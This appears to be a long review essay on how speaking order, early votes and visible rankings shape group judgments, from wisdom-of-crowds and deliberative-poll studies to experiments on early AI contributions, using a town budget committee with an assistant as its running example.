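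Part of that improvement came from luck in the choice of questions. Lorenz and colleagues combined the answers with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few enormous guesses than an ordinary average does. On all six questions, the geometric mean of the first answers was too low. For the border, it was 338 kilometres, less than half the true length of 734. The ordinary average was too high every time, so students who moved towards it mostly moved in the right direction. With different questions, the same behaviour could have made the group less accurate. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* reproduces these results with a mathematical model in which a crowd's starting point determines whether influence helps.

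Individuals may become more accurate even when the group does not. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports an experiment in which groups of six guessed proportions on a scale of 0 to 100. The typical person's error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after they saw others' answers, and to 9.8 after another round. Both can be true under the variance formula for the committee's average, since influence can make each person more accurate while also making their errors more alike.

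In 2017, Joshua Becker and colleagues reported more favourable results from an experiment with 1,360 people in online networks. Where everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate as people revised their answers. The people who were most accurate at the start tended to revise least, so they pulled the others towards the truth. Where one central person influenced everybody, the group moved towards that person's answer whether or not it was good. An assistant that posts to the whole committee resembles that central person.

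The two experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lorenz and colleagues found that estimates became less varied and people more confident, but the group's error did not change significantly. In Becker's networks, estimates became more accurate when influence was spread evenly. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 people. They concluded that the effect of concentrating influence depends on how people's first estimates are distributed, so the network's structure alone does not determine whether influence improves accuracy. For example, one prominent estimate of the price of a roof can help a committee if most members start far too low and the estimate is nearer the truth, but the same estimate may do harm if the members' errors already cancel out.

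In both experiments, people gave a first answer before seeing anyone else's, so neither measured the advantage of speaking first. They come closer to testing what supporters of waiting recommend, and read this way, the results are encouraging. If people answer alone first and no single person dominates, they can see one another's answers without making the group less accurate. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Frey and van de Rijt report harm when people decide one after another, as the cascade calculation predicts.

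Speaking confidently can have a similar effect to speaking first. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) showed 59 people another person's answer to a factual question and how confident that person was, then recorded how they revised their own answers. In simulations based on these revisions, a highly confident individual could draw a group's opinions together, as could a large enough cluster of people who already agreed. An assistant that proposes a budget without expressing doubt may therefore draw the committee toward that figure even if it speaks third.

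### When order matters most

Speaking order matters more when people are unsure. In the bridge example, if each person's evidence is right 90 per cent of the time, a cascade is wrong only about 1 per cent of the time. If each person's evidence is right 55 per cent of the time, a cascade is wrong 40 per cent of the time. A committee that knows the price of a roof can ignore a bad opening figure, but one that has never bought a roof has little basis for rejecting it.

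Rafiee Rad and colleagues argue that for questions without a correct answer, such as how to divide the budget, much of the value of deliberation lies in treating people fairly. They therefore consider it a fault in itself to give extra influence to whoever speaks first. This extra influence also gives members a reason to compete for the first turn, or to get the assistant to speak for them.

Public commitment can strengthen or weaken the effect of speaking order. Someone who has to answer aloud after three colleagues have agreed is under pressure to join them, but has a reason to hold out if they have already written down a different figure. Commitment can even matter more than order. In Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model, if the member who wants 60,000 pounds repeats that figure in every round, the other four eventually arrive at it too, whether that member speaks first or last. A pinned proposal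 that the assistant never revises could have a similar effect if members keep returning to it.

The cascade models depend most heavily on the assumption that people see others' choices but not the evidence behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a group in which everyone can see the evidence. People there may still follow the majority, but evidence keeps accumulating, and enough of it on the other side will change their minds. Banerjee adds that herding does not arise when people's choices fully reveal what they know. Naming a sum reveals more than approving someone else's, and giving a reason reveals still more. If the member who knows about the insurer only approves the assistant's 50,000 pounds for the library, the others don't learn what that member knows, but if the member writes "30,000, because the insurer is paying for the roof", they can use that fact even if it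 comes after three approvals.

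## Whether online threads and deliberative polls keep the direction of their first contributions

In most of the experiments so far, a small group of people saw one another's choices or estimates and then made their own. Websites also count the votes or downloads that each item has received, and many move the popular items to the top, where more people see them. Organisers of deliberative polls instead keep participants' opinions private and give everybody the same briefing before anyone speaks. Early contributions seem to have more lasting effects on the websites, but the two settings differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which of the polls' precautions explain the difference.

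### Eight copies of one music site

A single thread cannot show whether its opening mattered, because nobody knows how it would have gone with a different one. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running several copies of a music site, Music Lab. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The site randomly assigned each person in this second group to one of eight "worlds". Every world began with no downloads and counted only its own, so the worlds differed only in who joined them and in what order.

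A song's share of the downloads varied more between two worlds than between two random halves of the group that saw no download counts. In all eight worlds, the popular songs were also further ahead of the unpopular ones than they were in that group.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent listeners. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. If budget proposals follow the same pattern, a foolish split of the town committee's money would probably fail no matter who proposed it, but the order of proposals could determine which of two reasonable splits won.

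The researchers left the first downloads to chance, so the experiment does not measure how much an early lead affects a song's final popularity. A follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, came closer to measuring this by showing people false download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the reversed ranking did not hold for the market as a whole.

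### One vote on a new comment

Comments resemble group chat messages more than songs do. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor reported an experiment on a news site where, as on Reddit, users post links and comments and vote them up or down. Over five months, the researchers randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment was 32 per cent more likely to vote it up if it had received the researchers' up-vote. That one vote raised comments' final ratings by 25 per cent on average.

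An artificial down-vote had no lasting effect on average, because up-votes from people who seemed to be correcting it cancelled out the further down-votes it attracted. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, suggested that the difference between up-votes and down-votes might reflect the general friendliness of that site, whose users were already inclined to vote comments up.

The first vote could have changed people's opinions, or it could have attracted voters who would have liked the comment anyway. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) explains that the team followed the same users over time to tell these apart. They found little sign that the artificial votes brought in a different kind of voter, and some groups of users cast a larger share of up-votes on the treated comments. Changed opinions therefore explain at least part of the effect. The effect appeared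 in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, technology, general news or entertainment, so it is unclear whether it would appear in a discussion of a town budget, which could count as either politics or economics.

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar experiment on Reddit with 93,019 posts and about 96,000 comments. They added one vote at random and recorded the score four days later.

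| What received the extra vote | Average effect of an up-vote | Average effect of a down-vote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the first site (Muchnik and colleagues) | 25% higher | No lasting effect |
| Posts on Reddit (Glenski and Weninger) | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Comments on Reddit (Glenski and Weninger) | No significant change | 37% lower |

The two sites' ranking rules may explain why down-votes did more damage on Reddit. The first site listed comments by date, so a down-vote didn't move a comment and readers could still correct its score. Reddit ranks comments by their votes and shows only the top 200 by default, so in a long thread one down-vote may hide a comment from people who would have up-voted it. Glenski and Weninger also think up-votes helped posts mainly by making them more visible.

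The Reddit averages are less reliable than they look, because most posts ended with a score of 2 or less while a few reached thousands. Statistical tests that compared all the scores, not just the averages, did detect a difference for up-voted comments.

In a team channel, a thumbs-up under the assistant's proposal is the closest equivalent to a first vote. These experiments suggest that it could attract more approvals, and that an early thumbs-down would have less effect as long as the proposal stays in view. But the 25 per cent increase was in ratings, and it does not measure how far anyone's opinion moved. The voters were also strangers who had no joint decision to make and could approve any number of comments.

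### Being early and being ranked high

An early contribution on a site like Reddit has more time to collect votes, which move it up the page. Its success could then come from its early arrival, its visible score or its place on the page. *Consumers and Curators* (2017) recorded what Reddit users clicked on and found that they were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth, but the top post may also have been better. To separate these causes, researchers have to control the order themselves.

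Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, tested how position affects attention using a list of 100 science stories. They asked online workers to vote for the stories they found interesting, without showing them anyone else's votes. When each worker saw the stories in a new random order, a story at the top received about five times as much attention as one lower down.

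Other workers saw the stories ranked by votes, with the most popular first. After about fifty people had voted, this order almost stopped changing, because the stories at the top collected votes faster than the rest. The early votes therefore largely determined which stories later workers looked at. Lerman and Hogg ran this version twice with different people. Among the most appealing quarter of the stories, the votes in the two runs were statistically consistent with being unrelated.

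In a second set of experiments in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, Hogg and Lerman (2014) also showed participants the vote counts. They estimated how many votes each story would have received from its position and appeal alone, and compared this with the votes it actually received. Relative to that estimate, stories with the highest counts did about twice as well as those with the lowest. The corresponding differences were about fourfold for position and threefold for appeal.

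Music Lab fits this pattern. In its first experiment, songs appeared in random order for each participant, so those with more downloads were not placed higher. Outcomes still became more unequal and less predictable. Both effects grew in the second experiment, which listed songs by downloads. Visible counts therefore have some influence on their own, and ranking by popularity increases it.

Being early also matters less in itself than one might expect. Glenski and Weninger delayed some of their votes by up to an hour. On posts, a late vote had almost as much effect as an immediate one. On comments, the effect of an up-vote weakened with delay and was no longer clear after an hour, perhaps because readers had moved on.

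Live sites rarely allow experiments of this kind. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) proposes using an instrumental variable instead, which is something that affects how many votes an item already has but has no other connection to the votes that follow.

An assistant that answers first in an ordinary channel has only the advantage of being early. If someone pins its answer, or the site places an AI summary above the comments, the assistant also gains the advantage of position, which was larger in these experiments. Position matters most in long threads, where nobody reads every message. It should matter less in the town committee's chat, because five people can read everything posted there.

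### The tone and order of the first comments

Votes and downloads measure what people liked, but not how they argued or what they concluded. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) had online workers take a quiz and then comment on an article about the 2016 Democratic primaries. The quiz was either easy or hard, which was meant to put them in a good or bad mood. The first three comments under the article were abusive for some participants and harmless for others.

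After the easy quiz, 35 per cent of participants' posts were abusive or otherwise trolling when the first comments were harmless, compared with 47 per cent when they were abusive. After the hard quiz, the figures were 49 and 68 per cent. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in 16 million posts on CNN.com, where people were more likely to write a post that others flagged if earlier posts in the discussion had been flagged. The abusive comments in the experiment both came first and stood at the top, so we can't tell how much each mattered. The experiment still shows that strangers pick up the tone of an opening. If the same is true of politeness, a courteous first reply from an assistant could help even where giving its opinion would not.

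The wording of the opening post may matter too. *Causal Language in Post Titles Shapes Deeper Topological Structures of Online Conversations* (2026) reports that posts with causal language in the title led to longer chains of replies, and that the difference appeared early in the thread. The differences were modest. Longer chains don't show that people kept to the direction the title suggested, because a longer exchange gives them more chances to change direction.

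Making good comments more prominent can improve the comments that follow. *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square* (2017) describes a Facebook experiment that ranked comments for some viewers by other users' reactions. Those viewers saw better comments and wrote better ones in response. Supporters of an assistant that speaks early could cite this result if the assistant's comment is among the better ones.

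There is less evidence on whether the order of comments changes readers' conclusions. In *CommSense*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 students the same hotel reviews, with the positive ones first, the negative ones first or the two mixed, and asked them to think aloud. The students formed an initial impression, looked for evidence, revised their beliefs and then reached a judgment. As they read, some lost track of what they had wanted from a hotel. With so few participants, the study is more useful for describing how a first impression becomes established than for measuring how much it changes people's conclusions.

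### How a deliberative poll limits the first speaker

In a deliberative poll, hundreds of people may discuss the same policy over a weekend. The procedure gives the first person to speak few ways to influence the result:

1. **First survey.** Organisers recruit a random sample of the public and record each person's opinions before any discussion.
2. **Briefing.** Everyone receives balanced, accurate materials in advance, so the first speaker is not the first source of information or arguments.
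3. **Random groups.** Organisers assign people to small groups at random. A persuasive first speaker reaches only that group, and in another group the first speaker may argue the opposite.
4. **Moderated discussion.** Trained moderators, who are facilitators in the sense used here, guide the conversation lightly. They discourage votes, shows of hands and statements of which policy someone prefers. People can still discuss what each policy would do and whether that would be good.
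5. **Expert panels.** The groups come together to question policy experts, who can correct a mistake that one group accepted early on.
6. **Confidential questionnaire.** Each person answers the survey again in private. The groups do not have to agree on anything, so nobody has to give in for the sake of a decision.

An early opinion therefore can't build up a visible score or move up a ranked list. The town committee could copy most of these steps, but it must eventually agree on a budget.

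### What happened in 21 polls

Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn looked for three kinds of distortion in 21 deliberative polls. They had a stake in the results, since Fishkin devised the method. Eleven of the polls took place in the United States, five in Britain and the rest in the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria. The polls had 5,736 participants in 372 small groups, an average of about 15 people per group. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs.

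The researchers placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared each group before and after deliberation. Homogenisation meant the members' opinions became less spread out. Polarisation meant the group's average moved towards the end of the scale it was already nearer. Domination meant the average moved towards the initial opinion of the group's more advantaged members, who were the men, the better educated, the richer, or people with all three advantages.

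| Distortion | Share of cases in which it occurred | Average size on the 0 to 1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination, by type of advantage | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

If discussion had no tendency either way, each share would be about 50 per cent. Only homogenisation was more common than its opposite, and it was slight, about what would result if two people in a group of twenty moved a tenth of the scale towards the average. On average, groups moved slightly away from the nearer extreme. They also moved slightly away from the views of their better-educated members and of those with all three advantages, and slightly towards the views of the men. They hardly moved towards or away from the views of the richer members.

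This was true even though the typical participant's opinion moved by 0.203, about a fifth of the scale. Many of these moves cancelled out, but the average opinion of a whole sample still shifted by 0.092.

The homogenisation figure also gives a rough idea of how strongly first speakers could have influenced their groups. If everyone moves some fraction of the way towards one person's opinion, the spread of opinions shrinks by the same fraction. If the standard deviation starts at 0.25 and everyone moves halfway to the first speaker, as equals do in Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model, it falls by 0.125. The observed fall of 0.013 corresponds to moving only about 5 per cent of the way. First speakers may have had a stronger pull than this if the briefing or the experts pushed people apart. The average could also hide some groups in which one speaker prevailed.

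Other work also suggests that organised deliberation can change minds without driving groups to extremes. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) randomly assigned participants in a large experiment to small groups and measured how members persuaded one another. They found persuasion rather than the polarisation expected from small-group research. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to people taking up well-reasoned arguments, and warns that standard measures of polarisation may miss complex shifts in opinion.

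### Domination, framing and an untested question

Critics such as Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young argue that deliberation favours people who are used to speaking in a formal, reasoned style, who tend to be privileged already. Transcripts from a 2021 online deliberative poll of young Americans partly support this claim. Men spoke for 34 per cent longer than women on the first day and 54 per cent longer on the second, after allowing for race and education. White participants and those with more education also spoke for longer.

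This did not give advantaged members control over opinions. Groups moved towards these members' views in 48 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on how advantage is defined, again close to half. The same analysis tested whether people moved towards the most expressive quarter of their group, meaning those who spoke longest and most often, gave the most arguments and used the most formal language. A person's distance from these members had a direct effect on their later opinion on only two of the eight topics, and the two effects were in opposite directions. Most participants were students and not a random sample of the public, so the result may not apply to other polls.

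Critics have stronger evidence from discussions with fewer safeguards. Macartan Humphreys, William Masters and Martin Sandbu studied a loosely structured public deliberation in São Tomé and Príncipe, where well-educated discussion leaders strongly influenced less educated participants. This is a reason to worry about having an assistant lead a discussion, since people may treat it much like a well-educated leader. Research on juries, which unlike deliberative polls have to reach a verdict, has found that jurors of colour changed their opinions more often than White jurors did.

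Framing is harder to rule out. Every group in a poll reads the same briefing and questions the same experts, so a slant in either would push all the groups in the same direction. If a briefing on the town's budget described only repairs, every group could neglect the library's opening hours. The three measures of distortion compare a group's opinions before and after, so they could show little homogenisation, polarisation or domination even with such a slant. The shift of 0.092 in the average opinion may be learning, framing or both. To find out, organisers would have to give different briefings to randomly chosen groups.

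Nobody appears to have tested speaking order in a deliberative poll. The measures of domination concern who people are, and the 2021 analysis concerns how much they say, so neither shows whether it matters who speaks first. A first speaker could have considerable influence without affecting the averages for polarisation and domination, because shifts in different groups can cancel out. For example, one group's first speaker might pull it towards higher taxes and another's towards lower ones.

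It would not be difficult to test whether groups follow their first speaker, because organisers of deliberative polls already record everyone's opinion in advance, and the online platform in the 2021 poll logged each turn. They could choose the first speaker in each group at random and check whether the group's final average is closer to that person's original opinion than to the opinions of those who spoke later. The same design would measure an assistant's influence if the assistant opened some of the discussions with a prepared argument.

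### Why the comparison proves less than it seems to

Studies of websites and studies of deliberative polls measure different things, so comparing them does not show that the polls' safeguards protect groups from the early influence seen on websites. A song's download total includes its early downloads, so an early lead is part of the final result even if later visitors ignore it. A deliberative poll counts each person's final opinion once, however early that person spoke.

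People on a music site also have to choose what to look at, so they may never hear a good song near the bottom of the list, whereas the members of a small group hear everyone who speaks. Listeners choose in minutes and mostly by taste, while poll participants may spend a weekend with information about a public policy. Poll organizers also pay people to attend who would never have joined such a discussion on their own.

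The polls show that a carefully organised discussion need not end in conformity, but they do not show which precautions prevent it. Luskin and colleagues think that three features probably matter most: the groups do not have to reach a decision, nobody announces a preference along the way, and random sampling makes the groups varied. All 21 polls shared these features, so comparing the polls cannot show what each feature contributes. Organisers could test the effect of announcing preferences by letting some randomly chosen groups hold a show of hands after the first speaker and leaving everything else the same.

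### What a thread or team channel could borrow

Hiding early votes is the easiest safeguard to copy. In Hogg and Lerman's experiments, hiding vote counts made people rely more on their own judgment. Workers who saw no counts spent about 40 seconds longer on the task. Among workers who opened any stories, those without counts opened 4.3 on average, and those with counts opened 2.5. Workers without counts voted for half of the stories they opened, compared with 66 per cent when counts were visible, and their votes were more evenly spread.

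Showing vote counts did not clearly make a story's votes better reflect its appeal. Hogg and Lerman compared each story's votes with its appeal, which they estimated from people who saw the stories in random order. When everyone saw the same fixed order, the correlation was 0.45 without vote counts and 0.34 with them. When the story with the latest vote moved to the top, the correlation was 0.77 without counts and 0.79 with them. Chance could explain both differences between showing and hiding counts, but the order of the stories had a large effect.

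The fixed order also produced very consistent results. With counts hidden, the votes of two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.87, even though the votes were a poor guide to the stories' appeal. The same stories did well each time because they were always at the top. If one assistant opened every town's discussion with the same proposal, the towns might agree with one another for the same reason. A researcher who looked only for differences between groups would miss the assistant's influence.

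A site can also hide scores from each person until they have voted. Glenski and Weninger report that Wu and Huberman compared two platforms, one of which did this. Ratings on that platform followed regular patterns, while opinions on the other, which showed earlier ratings, tended to be either neutral or polarised. The platforms may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give.

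Random order gives every item an equal chance of being seen, but in a long thread it also shows readers more of what does not interest them. In Lerman and Hogg's study, about 20 per cent of the first twenty stories in a random list came from the most appealing fifth, compared with at least 40 per cent for most people who saw the popular stories first. Putting the most recently recommended story at the top reflected people's preferences better than ranking by popularity did, and showed them more appealing stories than random order did. A committee with five proposals hardly needs this compromise, because everyone can read all five.

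Software can also help readers look past the first comments. Ouyang and colleagues built a browser tool that shows an overview of the topics in a set of comments, prompts people to reflect as they read and lets them collect evidence. In a test with 24 people, those who used it were more aware of possible bias and gave fuller reasons for their judgments than those who used an ordinary interface. As in the first study, the sample was small. An assistant could offer the same kind of help, but its overview would then be the first thing people read.

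If the town committee's members send in their proposals privately, as supporters of waiting suggest, the assistant could show the five proposals to each reader in a different random order and hide all reactions until everyone has voted. A stricter version, modeled on the deliberative polls, would have members keep their figures private and discuss only what the money would do until the final vote. This would stop anyone's figure from becoming an anchor, but the others would not learn if one member wanted something very different. An ordinary conversation is harder to rearrange, because replies make little sense out of order.

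All of these steps have to come before the assistant makes its own proposal, because shuffling the five figures does not help if they have all already moved towards the assistant's figure.

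## Whether an early AI contribution moves people more than a late one or a human one

People were influencing other people on the music site, in the comment threads and in the deliberative polls. An AI assistant might have more influence because people think it knows more, or less because they distrust it. Researchers have begun to test this, mostly by having people work alone with AI text. They have varied when the text appears, whose name is on it and how many AI advisers agree, but rarely more than one of these at a time. Most also used older models than the ones people now have in their team channels.

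### Ideas shown early or late

In *Creative Momentum Transfer*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 247 people for ways to reduce plastic pollution in cities. Each person wrote an answer for five to seven minutes, then had another five to seven minutes to improve it. Four of the five groups saw two or three ideas from GPT-4. Two of those groups saw the ideas before writing, and the other two saw them between the two rounds. In each pair, one group saw the heading "AI-generated ideas" and the other "Ideas from others". The fifth group saw no ideas.

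Three experts rated the final answers for creativity on a seven-point scale. People who saw the labelled ideas at the start scored highest, averaging 6.01, and people who saw none scored lowest, averaging 4.94. Both early groups did better than the late groups, which did better than the group without AI. The groups differed in the experts' ratings of novelty and usefulness but not of originality. GPT-4's ideas had scored 5.3 in an earlier rating, so borrowing from them could have improved an ordinary answer.

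Fan and colleagues also measured how far each answer's meaning was from GPT-4's text. The distance was 0.59 for people who saw labelled ideas early and 0.84 for people who saw none. People who saw ideas late gave more divergent answers than people who saw them early. The researchers describe the early groups as anchored, but the scores cannot show whether the anchoring was undue.

Timing also had a fairly small effect on distance, at least under the AI label. The average distance for everyone who saw that label, early or late, was 0.61, so if the early half averaged 0.59, the late half must have averaged about 0.63. People in the late groups began with their own ideas, but the distance fell by as much as 0.23 once they saw GPT-4's ideas. Thinking first therefore did not keep their final answers far from the AI's. Supporters of having the AI wait have a reason to record people's first answers,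 because the final ones may retain little of them.

Participants worked alone, so the result is only suggestive for groups. In a committee, an idea one member borrows can influence the next member, but somebody can also object to it. In the two group experiments described earlier, on energy drinks and product designs, early help also led to better results.

### An AI summary before or after people's own words

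Timing mattered more in an experiment where people also read what other people thought. Amazon shows an AI summary of customer reviews above the reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products, including a camera and a dog lead. Everyone read the product description first. Half then read the AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and half read the reviews before the summary. Everyone rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers reworded Amazon's real summaries, collected in spring 2025, to create a favourable and an unfavourable version for each product.

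The researchers estimate that the AI summary moved ratings about 0.9 points in its own direction when it came before the reviews and 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same effect in either position. Most of the difference came from unfavourable summaries, which lowered ratings by about 1.5 points when they came first and 0.6 when they came second. Favourable ones raised ratings by only 0.3 and 0.2 points. This may be because the product description had already made a good impression, leaving ratings more room to fall than to rise. If the same is true of budgets, an assistant that opens by criticising the park could change the committee's views more than one that opens by praising the library.

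Wang and colleagues measured how far ratings moved immediately after people read each source, so the figures do not show how much of the summary's early effect lasted. Some of it probably faded, because people who read the summary first still moved towards the reviews when the two disagreed. The summaries and reviews also differed in style and content. The reviews were in customers' own words and included stories, such as one about a photographer whose camera failed during a shoot, while each summary was a single paragraph of general remarks.

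People often failed to notice the summary's influence. It moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28 per cent of cases, but they ranked it more helpful than the reviews in only 16 per cent. A newspaper that asks readers whether the AI summary above the comments affects them may therefore get a misleading answer.

Early AI advice is less risky for doctors when the AI is good. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which clinicians scored 85 per cent on diagnostic cases when they had the AI's opinion first, 82 per cent when they had it second and 75 per cent when they used only conventional resources. The difference between the first two scores could easily be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who had the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who had it second (p = 0.026). The AI alone scored 87 per cent, so clinicians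 who moved towards its opinion early were usually right to do so.

### Fewer kinds of ideas

An assistant can give each person a better idea and still leave a group with less to choose from. In *When AI Joins the Brainstorm*, La Scala, Berney and colleagues (2025) had 96 people brainstorm with or without a language model that contributed its own ideas. People shared their ideas either live or in rounds. The AI's ideas were more original than theirs, but people who saw them came up with fewer and less original ideas themselves. Sharing in rounds strengthened collaboration but reduced the number of ideas each person produced. The experiment compared brainstorming with and without the AI, so it cannot show whether an equally inventive person would have had the same effect.

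Merely believing that a partner is a machine may have the opposite effect. In *Electronic Brainstorming With a Chatbot Partner*, an experiment from before ChatGPT, people produced about four more ideas when told their partner was a chatbot than when told it was a person. The researchers had expected people to worry less about being judged by a chatbot, but their data did not support this explanation. People may feel freer with a machine, but reading its ideas may still narrow their own.

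The narrowing is clearest when many people consult the same model. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) compared ideas that people produced with and without ChatGPT. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to *New in Nature*, published by Wharton's Mack Institute, which Terwiesch helps to direct, 94 per cent of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT had overlapping concepts, and nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas from people without ChatGPT were all different. Across five experiments, ChatGPT significantly reduced the diversity of ideas in 37 of 45 comparisons.

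These people did not see one another's ideas, so ChatGPT made their ideas more alike without any pressure to conform. Members of a single committee who all read the same message might converge even more, but they would at least see that they had converged, unlike the nine people who each came up with the castle.

The form of the help may matter as much as its timing. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026) asked 486 people for new uses for car sensors and had most of them refine their idea with an AI model before submitting it. When the model rewrote the idea, quality rose substantially, but the ideas became more alike and people felt less ownership of them. When the model asked questions instead, quality also rose, without reducing diversity or the sense of ownership. A second experiment with 640 people, on product ideas, supported these results. Everyone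 had an idea before the AI contributed, so having the AI go second did not by itself keep the ideas varied. This supports people who want the assistant to guide with questions, though the participants again worked alone.

### The same words from a person or an AI

The plastic pollution experiment showed people the same ideas under different headings, which roughly tests whether they treat a message differently because it comes from an AI. People who saw the heading "AI-generated ideas" wrote answers closer to GPT-4's text than people who saw "Ideas from others" (a distance of 0.61, compared with 0.73). They also said the ideas had influenced them more, rating the influence 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.4. The label changed the distance more than timing appears to have done among people who saw the AI label. One participant said the label made them "both more curious and more critical", but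 on average people who saw it borrowed more.

This apparent deference to AI is hard to interpret because "others" could mean experts or the previous ten participants. People can respond better to a named expert than to an AI. According to *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the same AI-written advice about half a standard deviation higher for quality and fit to the situation when it carried an expert's label than when it had no label. Changing the label on advice written in an expert's style made little difference.

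People can also be more forgiving of a person's mistakes than an AI's. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate how logical they found 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy. One, for example, argued that fear of snakes had long kept people in Nepal safe, so they should stick to the tradition. People had written all the comments with AI help, but each participant saw one of four labels or none.

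| Label on the comments | Average rating of fallacious comments, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Comments labelled as AI's scored about the same as comments with no label, so this does not look like a penalty for AI. The human label made people more lenient towards bad arguments but did not change their ratings of sound ones. People who saw the two mainly human labels also spent about three minutes less on the task, perhaps because they checked the reasoning less carefully. In the town committee, a weak argument for the library might therefore go unchallenged if the chair made it but draw an objection if the assistant did.

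Ratings of a message or its author don't show how far people will follow the message. In the newest test, the donation experiment by Maximilian Maier and colleagues, people decided how to split a possible prize of 97 pounds with a malaria charity. They preferred ChatGPT-5.5 to a human adviser, but the average donation was 25.80 pounds after AI advice, 28.30 after human advice and 30.40 with no advice, and chance could explain the differences. Likewise, people in the DeepMind charity study liked having a facilitator, though it did not measurably help them agree.

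However, when the advisers in this experiment suggested a donation, the average amounts were almost the same, at 36.70 pounds from ChatGPT and 35.90 from people. Because the advice was so similar, the equal donations that followed are weak evidence of which adviser people would follow if the two disagreed. ChatGPT also wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and it shared more facts and gave more reasons.

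Results are mixed on whether an AI or a human contribution moves people more, partly because the studies gave people different tasks. People who needed ideas borrowed more from text labelled as AI-written, while people judging an argument were more charitable when it came from a person. The committee does both in one conversation, so its members could use the assistant's list of options and still dismiss its case for any of them.

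### When several AI voices agree

A group chat may include several AI models, or several agents with different names from one product. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people each join a separate group chat with three agents, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each person stated an opinion and then went through four rounds of discussion. Some people discussed a factual claim and then a question of values, and others did the reverse.

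In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one opposed and two agreed. The diffusion condition began like the minority condition, but one supporter switched to opposing the participant in the third round and the other in the fourth.

On factual claims, a united majority changed people's opinions fastest and furthest. The change was 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations larger than in the diffusion condition, depending on when the researchers measured it. A lone dissenter changed opinions least. People's confidence rose quickly when they faced a majority. In the diffusion condition it rose later, as if people treated each agent that changed sides as new evidence, and it ended higher than in the minority condition. On questions of values, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

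The majority may have had more effect partly because participants heard more arguments, and not only because the agents agreed with each other. If each agent is counted once per round, participants faced opposition twelve times in the majority condition, seven times in the diffusion condition and four times in the minority condition. Some participants suspected coordinated pressure when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, and held to their original view more firmly. Some also dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men".

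Such suspicion is reasonable when all the agents run on one model, because three advisers that always make the same errors provide no more evidence than one. A committee that sees three assistants approve the same budget should ask whether they run on different models and whether they have read different documents.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested panels of advisers that differed. It asked 348 people in Japan to predict, from short profiles, whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars, would reoffend or would want a second date. Participants answered, saw advice and could then change their answer. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right in 70 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o put their explanations into ordinary sentences.

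In the first part of the study, 260 people had one, three or five advisers. With three advisers, people predicted income and dating more accurately than with one (73.7 against 70.6 per cent for income, 68 against 64 per cent for dating), but they did not predict reoffending significantly better. Five advisers did not improve accuracy further. If the advisers had erred independently, the majority of three would have been right 78 per cent of the time and the majority of five 84 per cent. But the advisers had all learned from the same records, so their errors probably overlapped, and people did not always follow the majority.

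How far the three advisers agreed had a large effect on whether people kept their own answer.

| Prediction | Kept a right answer when all three advisers were wrong | Kept a right answer when two of three were wrong | Switched to the right answer when all three advisers had it | Switched to the right answer when two of three had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
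| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

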